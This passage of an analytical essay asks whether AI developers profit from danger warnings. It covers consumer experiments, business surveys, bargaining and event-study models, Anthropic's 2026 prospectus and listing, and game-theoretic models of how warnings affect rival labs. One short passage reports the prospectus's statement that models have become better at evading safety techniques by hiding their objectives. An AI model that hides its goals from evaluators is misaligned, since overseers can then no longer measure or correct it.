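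Choice experiments come closer to real purchases because people must give up one thing to get another. *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, but Not for Green AI* (2022), by Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert, asked more than 1,000 Germans to choose between hypothetical AI assistants that differed in price and other features. Respondents valued an assistant that could explain its decisions, but a slightly higher price was enough to cancel that advantage. They hardly cared how much energy it used. An explanation helps the user, whereas energy use mostly affects other people. If the same pattern holds for safety, customers will pay a little for an AI that is less likely to mislead them and almost nothing for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.

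Even these choices were hypothetical, but experiments on online privacy have used real ones. They suggest that how a company presents a protection matters a great deal. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), Janice Tsai and colleagues had people shop with a search engine that displayed privacy ratings beside the results. They paid about 60 cents more, on purchases of roughly $15, to buy from sites with better ratings. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker got a less encouraging result in *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), when they offered students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology free pizza for their friends' email addresses. Students who said they cared about privacy handed over the addresses at about the same rate as the others.

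People choosing a chatbot see no safety rating beside the price, so their situation is closer to the students'. The students were also giving away someone else's privacy, and customers who ignore AI's wider risks are similarly accepting a danger that falls mostly on others.

The switch to Claude in February was a real choice, but it cannot show whether customers would pay extra for safety. Most of the new subscribers bought the $20-a-month plan, which cost the same as ChatGPT's standard paid plan, so a mild preference was enough to make someone switch. Switching was somewhat inconvenient, and customers may have lost their saved conversations, but Anthropic made it easier by letting them import another chatbot's memory of them.

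### Why companies choose a supplier

Anthropic's income depends more on company purchases than on app downloads. The American Bazaar reported that Sensor Tower expected consumers to spend about $4.2 billion on all AI apps in the first half of 2026. That is less than a fifth of what Anthropic alone would earn in six months at its June rate.

Businesses say that safety influences what they buy. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. As reasons for moving to a new language model, 46% of organisations cited security and safety, 44% cited price and 42% cited performance. These differences are too small to support a ranking. The survey also grouped security with safety, so respondents who chose that answer may have been thinking of leaks of company data rather than engineered pathogens. Menlo is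 not an independent source, because it has invested in Anthropic, which markets itself on safety.

Businesses seem to have behaved differently. Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11% had switched supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Menlo found that customers went to the best-performing model even when older ones became much cheaper. The upgrades suggest that customers cared most about performance once they had signed, but a reputation for safety may help a developer win customers in the first place, which this survey would not detect.

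PitchBook's figures also suggest that Anthropic's growth depends on existing customers spending more. PitchBook estimates that existing business customers increase their spending by at least 40% each year. They would have little reason to do so if the model were safe but not useful.

For some business customers, a supplier with firm principles is a risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that Figma, which makes design software, built features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies. In May Figma told investors that the government's dispute with Anthropic could damage those sales. The Pentagon's objection was more direct, since the limits that pleased consumers made Claude less useful to the armed forces. The judges who sided with the department thought it "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude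 to refuse tasks the department considered necessary, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Anthropic expects the effect on companies to continue. In its share prospectus, it warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to ask for extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

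Measuring a safety premium would require two models of equal ability, sold on similar terms by developers with different reputations for safety. Any difference in price might then reflect safety. Raw comparisons of revenue per user are misleading. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude earned about $2.76 per American mobile user in mid-2026 and ChatGPT about $1.74, but Claude has long been popular with programmers, who may be more willing to pay for a chatbot. ChatGPT's vast number of casual users who pay nothing also lowers its average.

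Comparing prices within one company is more informative, because its reputation is the same for every product. Anthropic charged five times as much for Claude Mythos Preview as for Claude Opus 4.6, and that difference must reflect ability, running costs or scarcity rather than reputation. Both prices could still include a safety premium, but it is probably small compared with the price of a more capable model.

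### How a developer can profit from safety

Even if nobody pays extra for a good reputation, a developer may earn more by making its model safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one AI provider sells access to several competing companies. For example, travel agencies might use a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings, exposing the agencies to fines or lost trade. Tsoy assumes that the provider has no liability and suffers no direct reputational harm, so its only reason to prevent such accidents is the fee it can charge.

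The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains over the fee with each agency separately. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

Suppose an agency gains *G* from using the chatbot, after subtracting the cost of accidents, and pays a fee of *T* above the cost of running the model. The standard economic theory of bargaining predicts the fee that makes this product as large as possible:

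(*G* − *T*)^(1 − φ) × *T*^φ

φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. The solution is *T* = φ*G*, so the provider receives a fixed share of the agency's gain. Fewer accidents increase *G* and therefore the fee.

For example, suppose the chatbot saves each of ten agencies 100 but causes each one 40 in accident costs, so *G* is 60. If both sides have equal bargaining power, each agency pays 30. If the provider halves the accident costs and the agencies do no safety training themselves, *G* rises to 80 and the fee to 40. The provider then earns an extra 10 from each agency, or 100 in total, so it will make the improvement if doing so costs less than 100.

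But the improvement is worth 200 to the provider and agencies together. If it costs 150, the provider will not make it, although they could all be better off if the agencies shared the cost. The agencies do not share it because each negotiates alone and would rather let the others pay. Tsoy therefore finds that the provider may spend less on safety than would be best even for the industry itself.

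The agencies tend to make the opposite mistake. One that has fewer accidents has lower costs, and so takes business from its rivals. Let *m* be the number of agencies and γ a measure of how similar their services are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For each dollar the whole industry gains when one agency lowers its accident costs, Tsoy's equations imply that the agency itself gains:

(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ)

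With five agencies and γ at 0.5, this comes to $2.33, of which $1.33 is a loss to the agency's four rivals. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than the five would choose if they acted together.

This rivalry can also benefit the provider. Agencies will pay more for the chatbot because turning it down means competing against others that have it. The provider captures more of this gain with a flat subscription than with a per-token fee, which raises an agency's costs with every sale and makes it less competitive. Tsoy therefore finds that subscriptions lead the provider to invest more in safety. But extra competitors leave each agency with fewer sales, and so with less to gain from preventing accidents.

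Tsoy's model gives a plausible commercial reason for much of the routine safety work AI developers do, such as training chatbots not to insult customers or give unqualified advice. It also explains why a developer might make safety claims to businesses, since a buyer who expects fewer accidents should accept a higher fee. In practice, the developer would first have to convince the buyer that the claim was true. The model leaves out this difficulty because it assumes companies already know how safe the AI is.

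Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and the reasoning would not easily extend to them. The provider earns a return only from preventing harm whose cost its customers would otherwise bear. Most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people who are not its customers, so preventing one would add little to *G* or to the fee.

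## What investors do: share prices, valuations and the Anthropic prospectus

Customers pay for what an AI model can do now, while investors pay for the profits its developer may earn over decades. A warning that made AI sound enormously powerful could therefore raise a company's value even if the warning sold no subscriptions. Share prices would be the best way to test this, but Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until 19 November 2026 and OpenAI still has none, so most of the evidence is indirect.

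### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moved around an announcement, compared with what the wider market predicts. Economists first use past prices, usually from several months, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

α is the share's usual daily drift, and β is its sensitivity to the market. The difference between the actual and expected returns is the abnormal return, which economists add up over a window of a few days.

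Suppose a listed AI developer issues a safety warning, and its shares have an α of zero and a β of 1.5.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.4% | +0.6% | +1.0% | +0.4% |
| Tuesday | +1.0% | +1.5% | +4.5% | +3.0% |
| Wednesday | −0.6% | −0.9% | −0.3% | +0.6% |

The abnormal return over the three days is 4%. The window includes Monday in case the news leaked, and Wednesday in case investors needed time to react.

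The 4% could still be luck. If the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% a day, the three-day standard deviation is 2 × √3, or about 3.5%. A movement of at least 4% in either direction would then happen about a quarter of the time without any news. An average of 4% across 25 separate warnings would be much more convincing, because the standard deviation of the average would be 0.7%.

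Event studies detect only surprises. If investors have heard an executive predict catastrophe many times, the next prediction may not move the share price, even if the first one did. The method also captures reactions to any other news in the same window. Developers often publish their warnings on the day they launch a model, so the abnormal return combines investors' reactions to the danger, the model's abilities and its pricing.

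### Substitutes for a share price

A private company's shares get a new price only when some are sold, and sales may be months apart, at prices negotiated in private. One substitute for researchers who want a daily price is the share price of a listed company that owns part of the private one, such as Amazon or Alphabet, which both own part of Anthropic. But suppose a company worth $2.5 trillion owns 10% of an AI lab worth $1 trillion. A warning that raised the lab's value by 5% would add $5 billion to the owner's stake. That is 0.2% of the owner's value, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading.

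Another substitute is a futures contract, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, that tracks a company's expected value before it lists. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) uses these contracts to study the launch of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Between 15 and 17 July, Anthropic's contract fell 1.8% and OpenAI's fell 5.0%. Taboga warns that thin trading may make these prices unreliable. He does not attribute the falls to Kimi K3, because the same days saw company earnings reports, a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

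Taboga's other case shows how much the results depend on the choice of window. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Most of the market reaction came between 24 and 27 January, when Nvidia lost 17%, so a three-day window around the release would have missed it.

### What listed shares show

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied how other companies' shares moved when leading developers released new models. They measured a company's exposure to AI by how much its shares tended to rise when people's use of AI grew quickly. Over five days around a frontier release, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjusting for other known influences on share returns, the gap was 0.9%, statistically significant only at the 10% level. Releases by less advanced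 developers had a weaker effect.

A new frontier model therefore seems to be good news for companies that investors expect to gain from AI. This does not show that investors like danger, because they also learned from each release what the model could do. Borri and colleagues cite an earlier study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, which found a gap of about 5% between more and less exposed companies after the launch of ChatGPT. The studies measure exposure differently, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a warning of catastrophe, so investors can evidently react well to a launch without one.

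Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, applied the method to announcements about what AI agents can do and describes the results as exploratory. The study has the same limitation, because these announcements were not about danger.

Economists call a risk "priced" if investors demand a higher average return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about it. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they discussed. The articles yielded a usable daily measure of news for four kinds of risk (privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm) but not for failures of AI safety, the category closest to the companies' warnings about losing control.

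Only the misinformation measure was reliably linked to share returns. Shares that were more sensitive to it earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than less sensitive ones, or roughly 6% to 7% a year, after adjustment for other risks. But Shen found that the articles behind the measure's largest peaks were mostly about government policy, such as the EU's AI Act and American executive orders, and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen infers that investors care about whether AI policy is clear or uncertain, which is plausible, though Shen reached this interpretation after seeing the results. If it is right, danger warnings affect share prices mainly when they make regulation more or less predictable.

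### The $965 billion valuation

The argument that warnings raised Anthropic's value rests mostly on timing. A funding round in May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement, valued the company at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

But Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between February and the start of June, to $47 billion, and a company growing that fast would normally become more valuable even if it issued no warnings. Its later accounts confirm the growth. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. These figures imply first-quarter revenue of about $4.6 billion, as much as in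 all of 2025.

One way to look for an effect of the warnings is to compare Anthropic's value with its revenue. The May valuation was about 20.5 times annualised revenue at the start of June. In November, Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualised revenue in the third quarter. Its value had risen by 55% and its revenue by 43%. Cash from the new shares accounts for about eight of the 12 percentage points between them, so little of the difference is left to attribute to the alarm of September and October.

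This comparison is rough because the $1.5 trillion is a rounded figure and Anthropic's revenue in November was probably higher than its third-quarter average. AI shares were also falling, which could have hidden some benefit from the warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, notes that some people had suggested a value of $2 trillion weeks earlier. Expectations therefore fell after the loudest warnings yet, but the market decline and Anthropic's slower growth could explain the fall.

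The order of events does not show whether the Mythos warning contributed to the May valuation, because the model's abilities could have led to both. Subtracting the part of the valuation explained by revenue would not solve this problem. If the warning attracted customers, it raised the valuation partly by increasing revenue, and the subtraction would remove that part of its effect.

Better evidence would come from what Anthropic told investors when it was raising money. Its presentations for the May round are private, but its prospectus is public.

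### What the prospectus says

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 as part of an S-1, the form that American companies file before selling shares to the public for the first time. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over important false statements or omissions in this document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic therefore had to be more careful in the prospectus than in an essay or interview.

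But companies have much more legal reason to fear omitting a risk than including an unnecessary one. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, calculates that the risk section takes up about 30% of the filing. This makes the mention of human extinction weaker evidence that Anthropic believes in the risk. Anthropic says, in a sentence quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That statement is true whether or not Anthropic shares the concerns.

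Anthropic's statements about its own models are more informative. It says in the prospectus that people have already bypassed its safeguards, and that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. According to Nolan, it also says that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that this may make their alignment harder to measure. Inventing such claims would be legally risky, because a shareholder could argue that they exaggerated the technology's power. The filing is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic's warnings about its models' abilities are not fabricated.

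Chakravorti points out that Anthropic lists its own public statements about AI as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation". If Claude caused serious harm, a victim's lawyer could quote Amodei's predictions to show that the company had foreseen it. Danger warnings are therefore not quite cheap talk, but this legal cost does not make them a good signal of sincerity. Spence's theory requires a signal to cost sincere companies less than insincere ones. A company that privately thought the danger was imaginary would expect few such lawsuits, so warnings would cost it less than they would cost a company that believed them.

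### A quieter tone for investors

Anthropic minimised danger in its prospectus, whereas it would be expected to emphasise danger if it thought that this impressed investors. Mowshowitz observes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical difficulties. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and so played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

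In the video Anthropic made for prospective shareholders, Amodei spoke of creating "an age of miracles", though Inquisitr notes that he also said the company must manage the risks carefully. He has been much blunter elsewhere, putting the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

Mowshowitz worries about extinction and may be quick to notice understatement, while ABC News and Nolan were struck by how much Anthropic disclosed. Both impressions can be right, because the roughly 90 pages on risk cover everything that might hurt the business, from competition to Amodei's reputation, and only a small part is about extinction.

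Anthropic's language was least alarming when it addressed investors, who set its share price. This is evidence against the theory that it warns of danger to raise that price, but it isn't conclusive, because lawyers prefer dull language and investors had already heard the warnings elsewhere. The difference in tone also counts slightly against the claim that the company simply says what it believes, because it evidently adjusts how strongly it speaks to suit its audience.

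Investors also learned how far Anthropic would go to act on its warnings. According to Mowshowitz, the company said it would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also told investors that it would fall behind its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. Using AI this way is one of the developments that most worry people who fear losing control of AI.

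### Harms that shareholders do not pay for

Chakravorti objects that the prospectus covers harms only when they might cost Anthropic money. For instance, it mentions people's over-reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. This is because a prospectus is meant to inform investors rather than the public. Share prices, likewise, reflect harms only when investors think they might cost the company money.

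A shareholder can lose only what the shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $15 billion, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. Insurance would not close the gap. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that even the entire industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

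Well-informed investors in this example would count no more than 15% of the danger, even if courts made the company pay all it could. They would have no financial reason to count extinction at all, since nobody would be left to own other investments. So investors might believe a company's warning of catastrophe and still expect to make money in the meantime. A rise in its share price after the warning would not show that they thought it was false.

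### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, just over two weeks ago. Anthropic (2026) proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share when it announced the offering, but settled on $83 on 18 November, as AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Sales of further shares later took the total to about $93.5 billion. OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

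| Date in 2026 | Share price | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| May, private funding round | – | $965 billion |
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November, close | Just over $97 | $1.8 trillion |
| Following week, low point | In the $70s | $1.3 to $1.4 trillion |
| 2 December, close | $111.78 | $2.0 trillion |

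The values after 18 November are the $1.5 trillion scaled in proportion to the share price. They swung by hundreds of billions of dollars within days, so an event study could not easily detect the effect of any one statement. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, blames the fall on a sell-off of AI shares during the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

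The recovery included the closest thing so far to a market test of whether danger raises Anthropic's value. Over the last weekend of November, a rumour spread that the company's AI had broken RSA-2048, a form of encryption that protects much of the internet. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose 15.86%, while the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). If the shares normally moved in line with the index, their abnormal return was 14.4%. If they normally moved twice as much, it was 13.0%. The shares had traded on only six previous days, too few to establish how strongly they responded to the index.

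News that would have alarmed most computer users coincided with a large gain for Anthropic's shareholders. But the shares had already risen by almost 11% on the Friday, and Amodei also published a proposal for federal oversight of AI on the Monday (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal*, 2026). Even if the rumour caused the whole gain, investors may have been responding to evidence of mathematical ability rather than to the danger.

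Anthropic did not exploit the fear. That evening it published research on a possible weakness in newer standards designed to withstand attack by future quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the research only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two standards, and that Anthropic said it posed no real-world risk to present security. If Anthropic had been trying to profit from alarm, it would have had reason to be vaguer about the risk.

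The shares held their gains on Tuesday morning, according to *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026). If investors had bought only because of the rumour, the price should have dropped once the research proved theoretical, but some may have suspected more was to come. On Wednesday 2 December, the National Security Agency said that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting encryption now in use.

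Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and four other companies issued a joint warning the same day, urging organisations to replace their encryption quickly. MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps* (2026) describes the reaction before the market opened on Thursday. Shares in the cybersecurity companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 10% and 8.5% because investors expected more demand for their services. Cloudflare, which had signed the warning and also sells security services, rose 11%. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell more than 12%.

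Anthropic's shares reached a record $123.18 during Thursday's trading, 10% above the previous close, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). This gain is harder to interpret than the security companies' gains. Investors learned at almost the same time that AI companies had made important discoveries and that those discoveries were dangerous, and US agencies had also reassured them that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

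## How a warning affects rival developers

If a danger warning shows customers how capable a model is, it also shows rival developers how far ahead the company is. A rival that learns it is behind may start its next training run sooner or move engineers onto the same problem, and the company that gave the warning may lose its lead. The marketing explanation for warnings includes the sales they might bring but leaves out this risk.

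Developers react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites this episode and models a lab's choice of whether to issue a warning that would help defenders but also alert a competitor.

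### Ding's model

The model has two labs, A and B, and runs in four steps.

1. Lab A privately learns whether it has reached an advanced stage, which gives it a valuable lead that B could still overtake. It also learns whether its tests have found a dangerous ability. Advanced projects produce such findings more often.
2. If A has a finding, it can publish the evidence or stay silent. Publishing costs something, because A must check the evidence and remove details that would help attackers. A cannot fake a finding.
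3. If A warns, defenders fix the weakness, which lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt both labs.
4. Lab B sees the warning or the silence, and either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates. Accelerating makes an accident more likely.

A warning gives B two reasons to change its plans, and they conflict. The confirmed danger makes rushing more costly, but the sign that A may be ahead makes catching up more valuable. In Ding's numerical example, accelerating is worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing if it is not. It costs B 3, plus another 3 once the danger is confirmed. B therefore gains from accelerating after a warning only if the probability that A is advanced is at least:

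*u* = (3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6

In the example, 70% of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced. B would accelerate if it saw a finding chosen at random. If fewer than 60% of these labs were advanced, no warning would trigger what Ding calls pursuit.

But A decides whether to publish a warning. If B accelerates in response, an advanced lab loses 3 and any other lab loses 1, because the advanced lab has more to lose. Suppose a warning brings A a private return of 4 before these losses, and the cost of publishing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If B never accelerated, a third of labs of each type would publish. Then 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated, only 8% of advanced labs and 25% of the others would publish. Then only 44% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and B would have no reason to accelerate.

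In equilibrium, B accelerates after 61% of warnings, which leads 18% of advanced labs and 28% of the others to report their findings. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced labs, so B does equally well whether or not it accelerates. Real companies do not choose their research schedules at random, but Ding shows that much the same happens if accelerating costs some rivals more than others. Only those with spare computers then accelerate.

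The probability of pursuit rises in proportion to A's return from warning, and reaches 100% when the return is:

*b*† = *K*ᴴ + (1 − *q*) *u* (*K*ᴴ − *K*ᴸ) / (*q* − *u*) = 3 + (0.3 × 0.6 × 2) / 0.1 = 6.6

Here *q* is the 70% share of advanced labs among those with findings, and *K*ᴴ and *K*ᴸ are the losses of 3 and 1 that pursuit causes. The table shows four cases. The first return, 0.75, is what A gains from the lower accident risk alone, and anything above that is an outside reward.

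| A's return from warning | Advanced labs that report a finding | Other labs that report a finding | Warnings that trigger pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

The accident risk in the example is 3.6% without any warnings, so all these changes are small. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data.

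### Who warns, and when warning helps

Advanced labs withhold findings more often than others. At a return of 4, a lab that would have to spend 3 on publishing will publish if it is not advanced and withhold the same evidence if it is. The public therefore hears least from the labs with the most valuable leads. If warnings were only advertisements, these labs would presumably issue the most, since they have the most to boast about.

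Ding also finds that a lab rewarded only by lower accident risk will warn only when warning lowers that risk. In the example, the defenders' repairs cut the risk by 3 percentage points, and a rival's acceleration adds 4. With no outside reward, B accelerates after 11% of warnings, so each warning reduces the risk by about 2.5 points on average. If B were likely enough to accelerate to cancel the benefit of the repairs, a lab that cared only about accident risk would not warn.

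This guarantee covers only accidents that would hurt the lab itself. If a warning protected the lab's own customers but sped up the race and endangered strangers, the lab could gain even though the world became less safe. The lab would also warn too rarely, because it ignores most of the harm it could prevent. With no outside reward, about 96% of the dangerous findings in the example stay secret.

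Outside rewards, such as publicity, subsidies or legal protection, bring out more findings but can break the guarantee. A small reward makes everyone safer, and the accident risk is lowest when A's total return is 2.475. Above 4.95, the extra pursuit adds more risk than the extra repairs remove. At 7, B accelerates after every warning, and each warning raises the accident risk by a point.

The sales that critics attribute to danger warnings would be an outside reward of this kind. If the critics are right, commercial gain could lead a company to publish an accurate warning that increases the danger. Outsiders might not notice the race speeding up, because the share of warnings that come from advanced labs stays at 60% for every return up to 6.6.

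Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, reach a similar conclusion about subsidies using a different model, in which companies compete to move first. They find that a moderate subsidy for disclosure is best and that policies that promote disclosure uniformly may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

### Confidential reports

A lab can avoid alerting its rivals by telling defenders privately. Ding assumes that a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning and so cuts the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. At the rewards in the third row of the table, a confidential report is worth 3.75 to A, compared with 4 for a public warning. An advanced lab gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially but avoids a possible loss of 3. It will go public only if the probability of pursuit is at most 0.25 / 3, or about 8%.

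With the confidential channel added, B accelerates after 8% of public warnings, down from 61%. If B accelerated more often, every advanced lab would report in private, and the only public warnings would come from labs not worth chasing. The share of labs that report a finding also rises, from 18% to 31% among advanced labs and from 28% to 33% among other labs. About a third of the advanced labs that report use the confidential channel. Accident risk falls by 0.159 points instead of 0.024.

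With the same numbers, compulsory publication could be dangerous. If every lab had to publish every finding, B would know that 70% of the findings came from advanced labs and would always accelerate, raising the accident risk by 0.2 points. If every lab had to report confidentially instead, the risk would fall by 0.4 points. The difference depends on Ding's assumption that acceleration adds more risk than repairs remove. Publication would be safer where repairs are more effective.

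Confidential reporting works in this way only if rivals do not find out, which is hard to ensure because some defenders are also rivals. Google, for example, was one of Anthropic's first partners for Mythos but also develops competing models. Governments are more neutral recipients. Ding cites a 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues for a coordinated system through which developers would report dangerous capabilities in confidence.

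The joint encryption warning of December 2026 had some features of such a system, because AI companies had also reported their findings to the US government. A joint warning alerts defenders without showing which company made the discovery, although in this case rumours had already pointed to Anthropic.

### When news of progress discourages a rival

In Ding's model, B speeds up because it can still catch A. Ding notes that if A's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage B. Other economists have studied companies that reveal their progress to discourage rivals.

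Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, considers two companies that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A company can prove it has made the first breakthrough without giving away the technology, much as Samsung did by showing a video of its folding phone. The effect on its rival depends on the rival's own progress. If progress is public and companies do not discount future profits, Kocourek's equations imply that a rival with no breakthrough works about 30% less hard when the other company has one, while a rival that already has a breakthrough works about 75% harder, because the two are then level and close to winning the patent.

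A company that reveals a breakthrough also puts itself at a disadvantage, since its rival will then keep its own progress secret. Kocourek's calculations show that companies reveal a breakthrough at once if research is hard, because the rival will probably be stuck for a long time and may become discouraged. If research is easy, they never reveal it. When the difficulty is intermediate, each company would like the other to reveal first.

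According to Ding, two papers from 2026 develop the idea. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao and co-authors point out that a rival learns from a milestone both that the goal is achievable, which is encouraging, and that it is further behind than it thought, which is discouraging. In their model, companies announce milestones when the discouragement outweighs the encouragement.

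Drug companies seem to respond in both ways. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used data on individual clinical trials and found that when a competitor disclosed that it had begun an early trial, companies invested less in the same field if the competitor was strong and more if it was weak. Competition also affects whether drug companies disclose their own trial results. Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a company 13% less likely to report them.

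A rival's success probably discourages AI developers less than it discourages drug companies. A patent shuts out the company that comes second, whereas OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5 even though Anthropic had announced a model of similar hacking ability two weeks earlier. A lab that hears of a rival's success learns that the goal is achievable, which removes one of the main risks of pursuing it. Some executives believe that the first company to build superintelligence will win almost everything. If they are right, the race is more like one for a patent, but their belief also gives them a reason to keep quiet about their progress. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that companies may hide their interim breakthroughs when the rewards for winning are very large.

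An experiment with a simplified AI race also suggests that pursuit is the more likely response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind in the race. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the risk in their game fell only on the player who took it, so the result may not carry over to dangers that all developers share.

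### Could a warning slow rivals down?

A rival that believes a warning may also decide that racing is too dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each race, pause or choose any speed in between. In the model, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate. If either company's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both companies race when the risk is low and hold back without government intervention when it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

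For a constant risk of disaster, their equations give a simple condition for both companies to do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing:

annual risk of disaster ≥ (1 − *g*) × (α − β)

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which both companies' profits grow if they race side by side. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half the top speed, the threshold is a 10% annual risk of ruin. At a 5% risk, both companies would earn more by racing, so they might accept that much danger. A warning that persuaded both to raise their estimate from 5% to 15% would give them a shared interest in slowing down, although each might still be tempted to break away.

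Other models give more pessimistic results. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, companies race even though they can expect to be worse off if they achieve AGI. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes companies that would stop if their rivals stopped but cannot observe each other well. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first. In both models, a company could fully believe a rival's warning and still keep racing.

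Economists also disagree about whether rivals should know more about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build up a lead before anyone notices. A warning that revealed progress might then help. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, find that better information increases the danger when teams cut corners on safety to finish first. The findings differ partly because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other as they go, so they can punish a rival they see breaking away. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so a team that knows the race is close takes more risk.

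In all these models of AI races, outside circumstances determine how much companies know about each other. Ding puts Biais, Landier and Vives's *The simple game theory of AI race* (2026) in the same group. Ding adds a model in which the lab that holds the evidence decides how much its rival learns.

### The model and actual warnings

In Ding's model, a warning proves that a danger exists but contains no direct information about the lab's progress. Actual warnings usually contain a lot of such information. Ding acknowledges that Anthropic published Mythos's benchmark results alongside its warning in April 2026, so OpenAI did not have to infer how good the model was.

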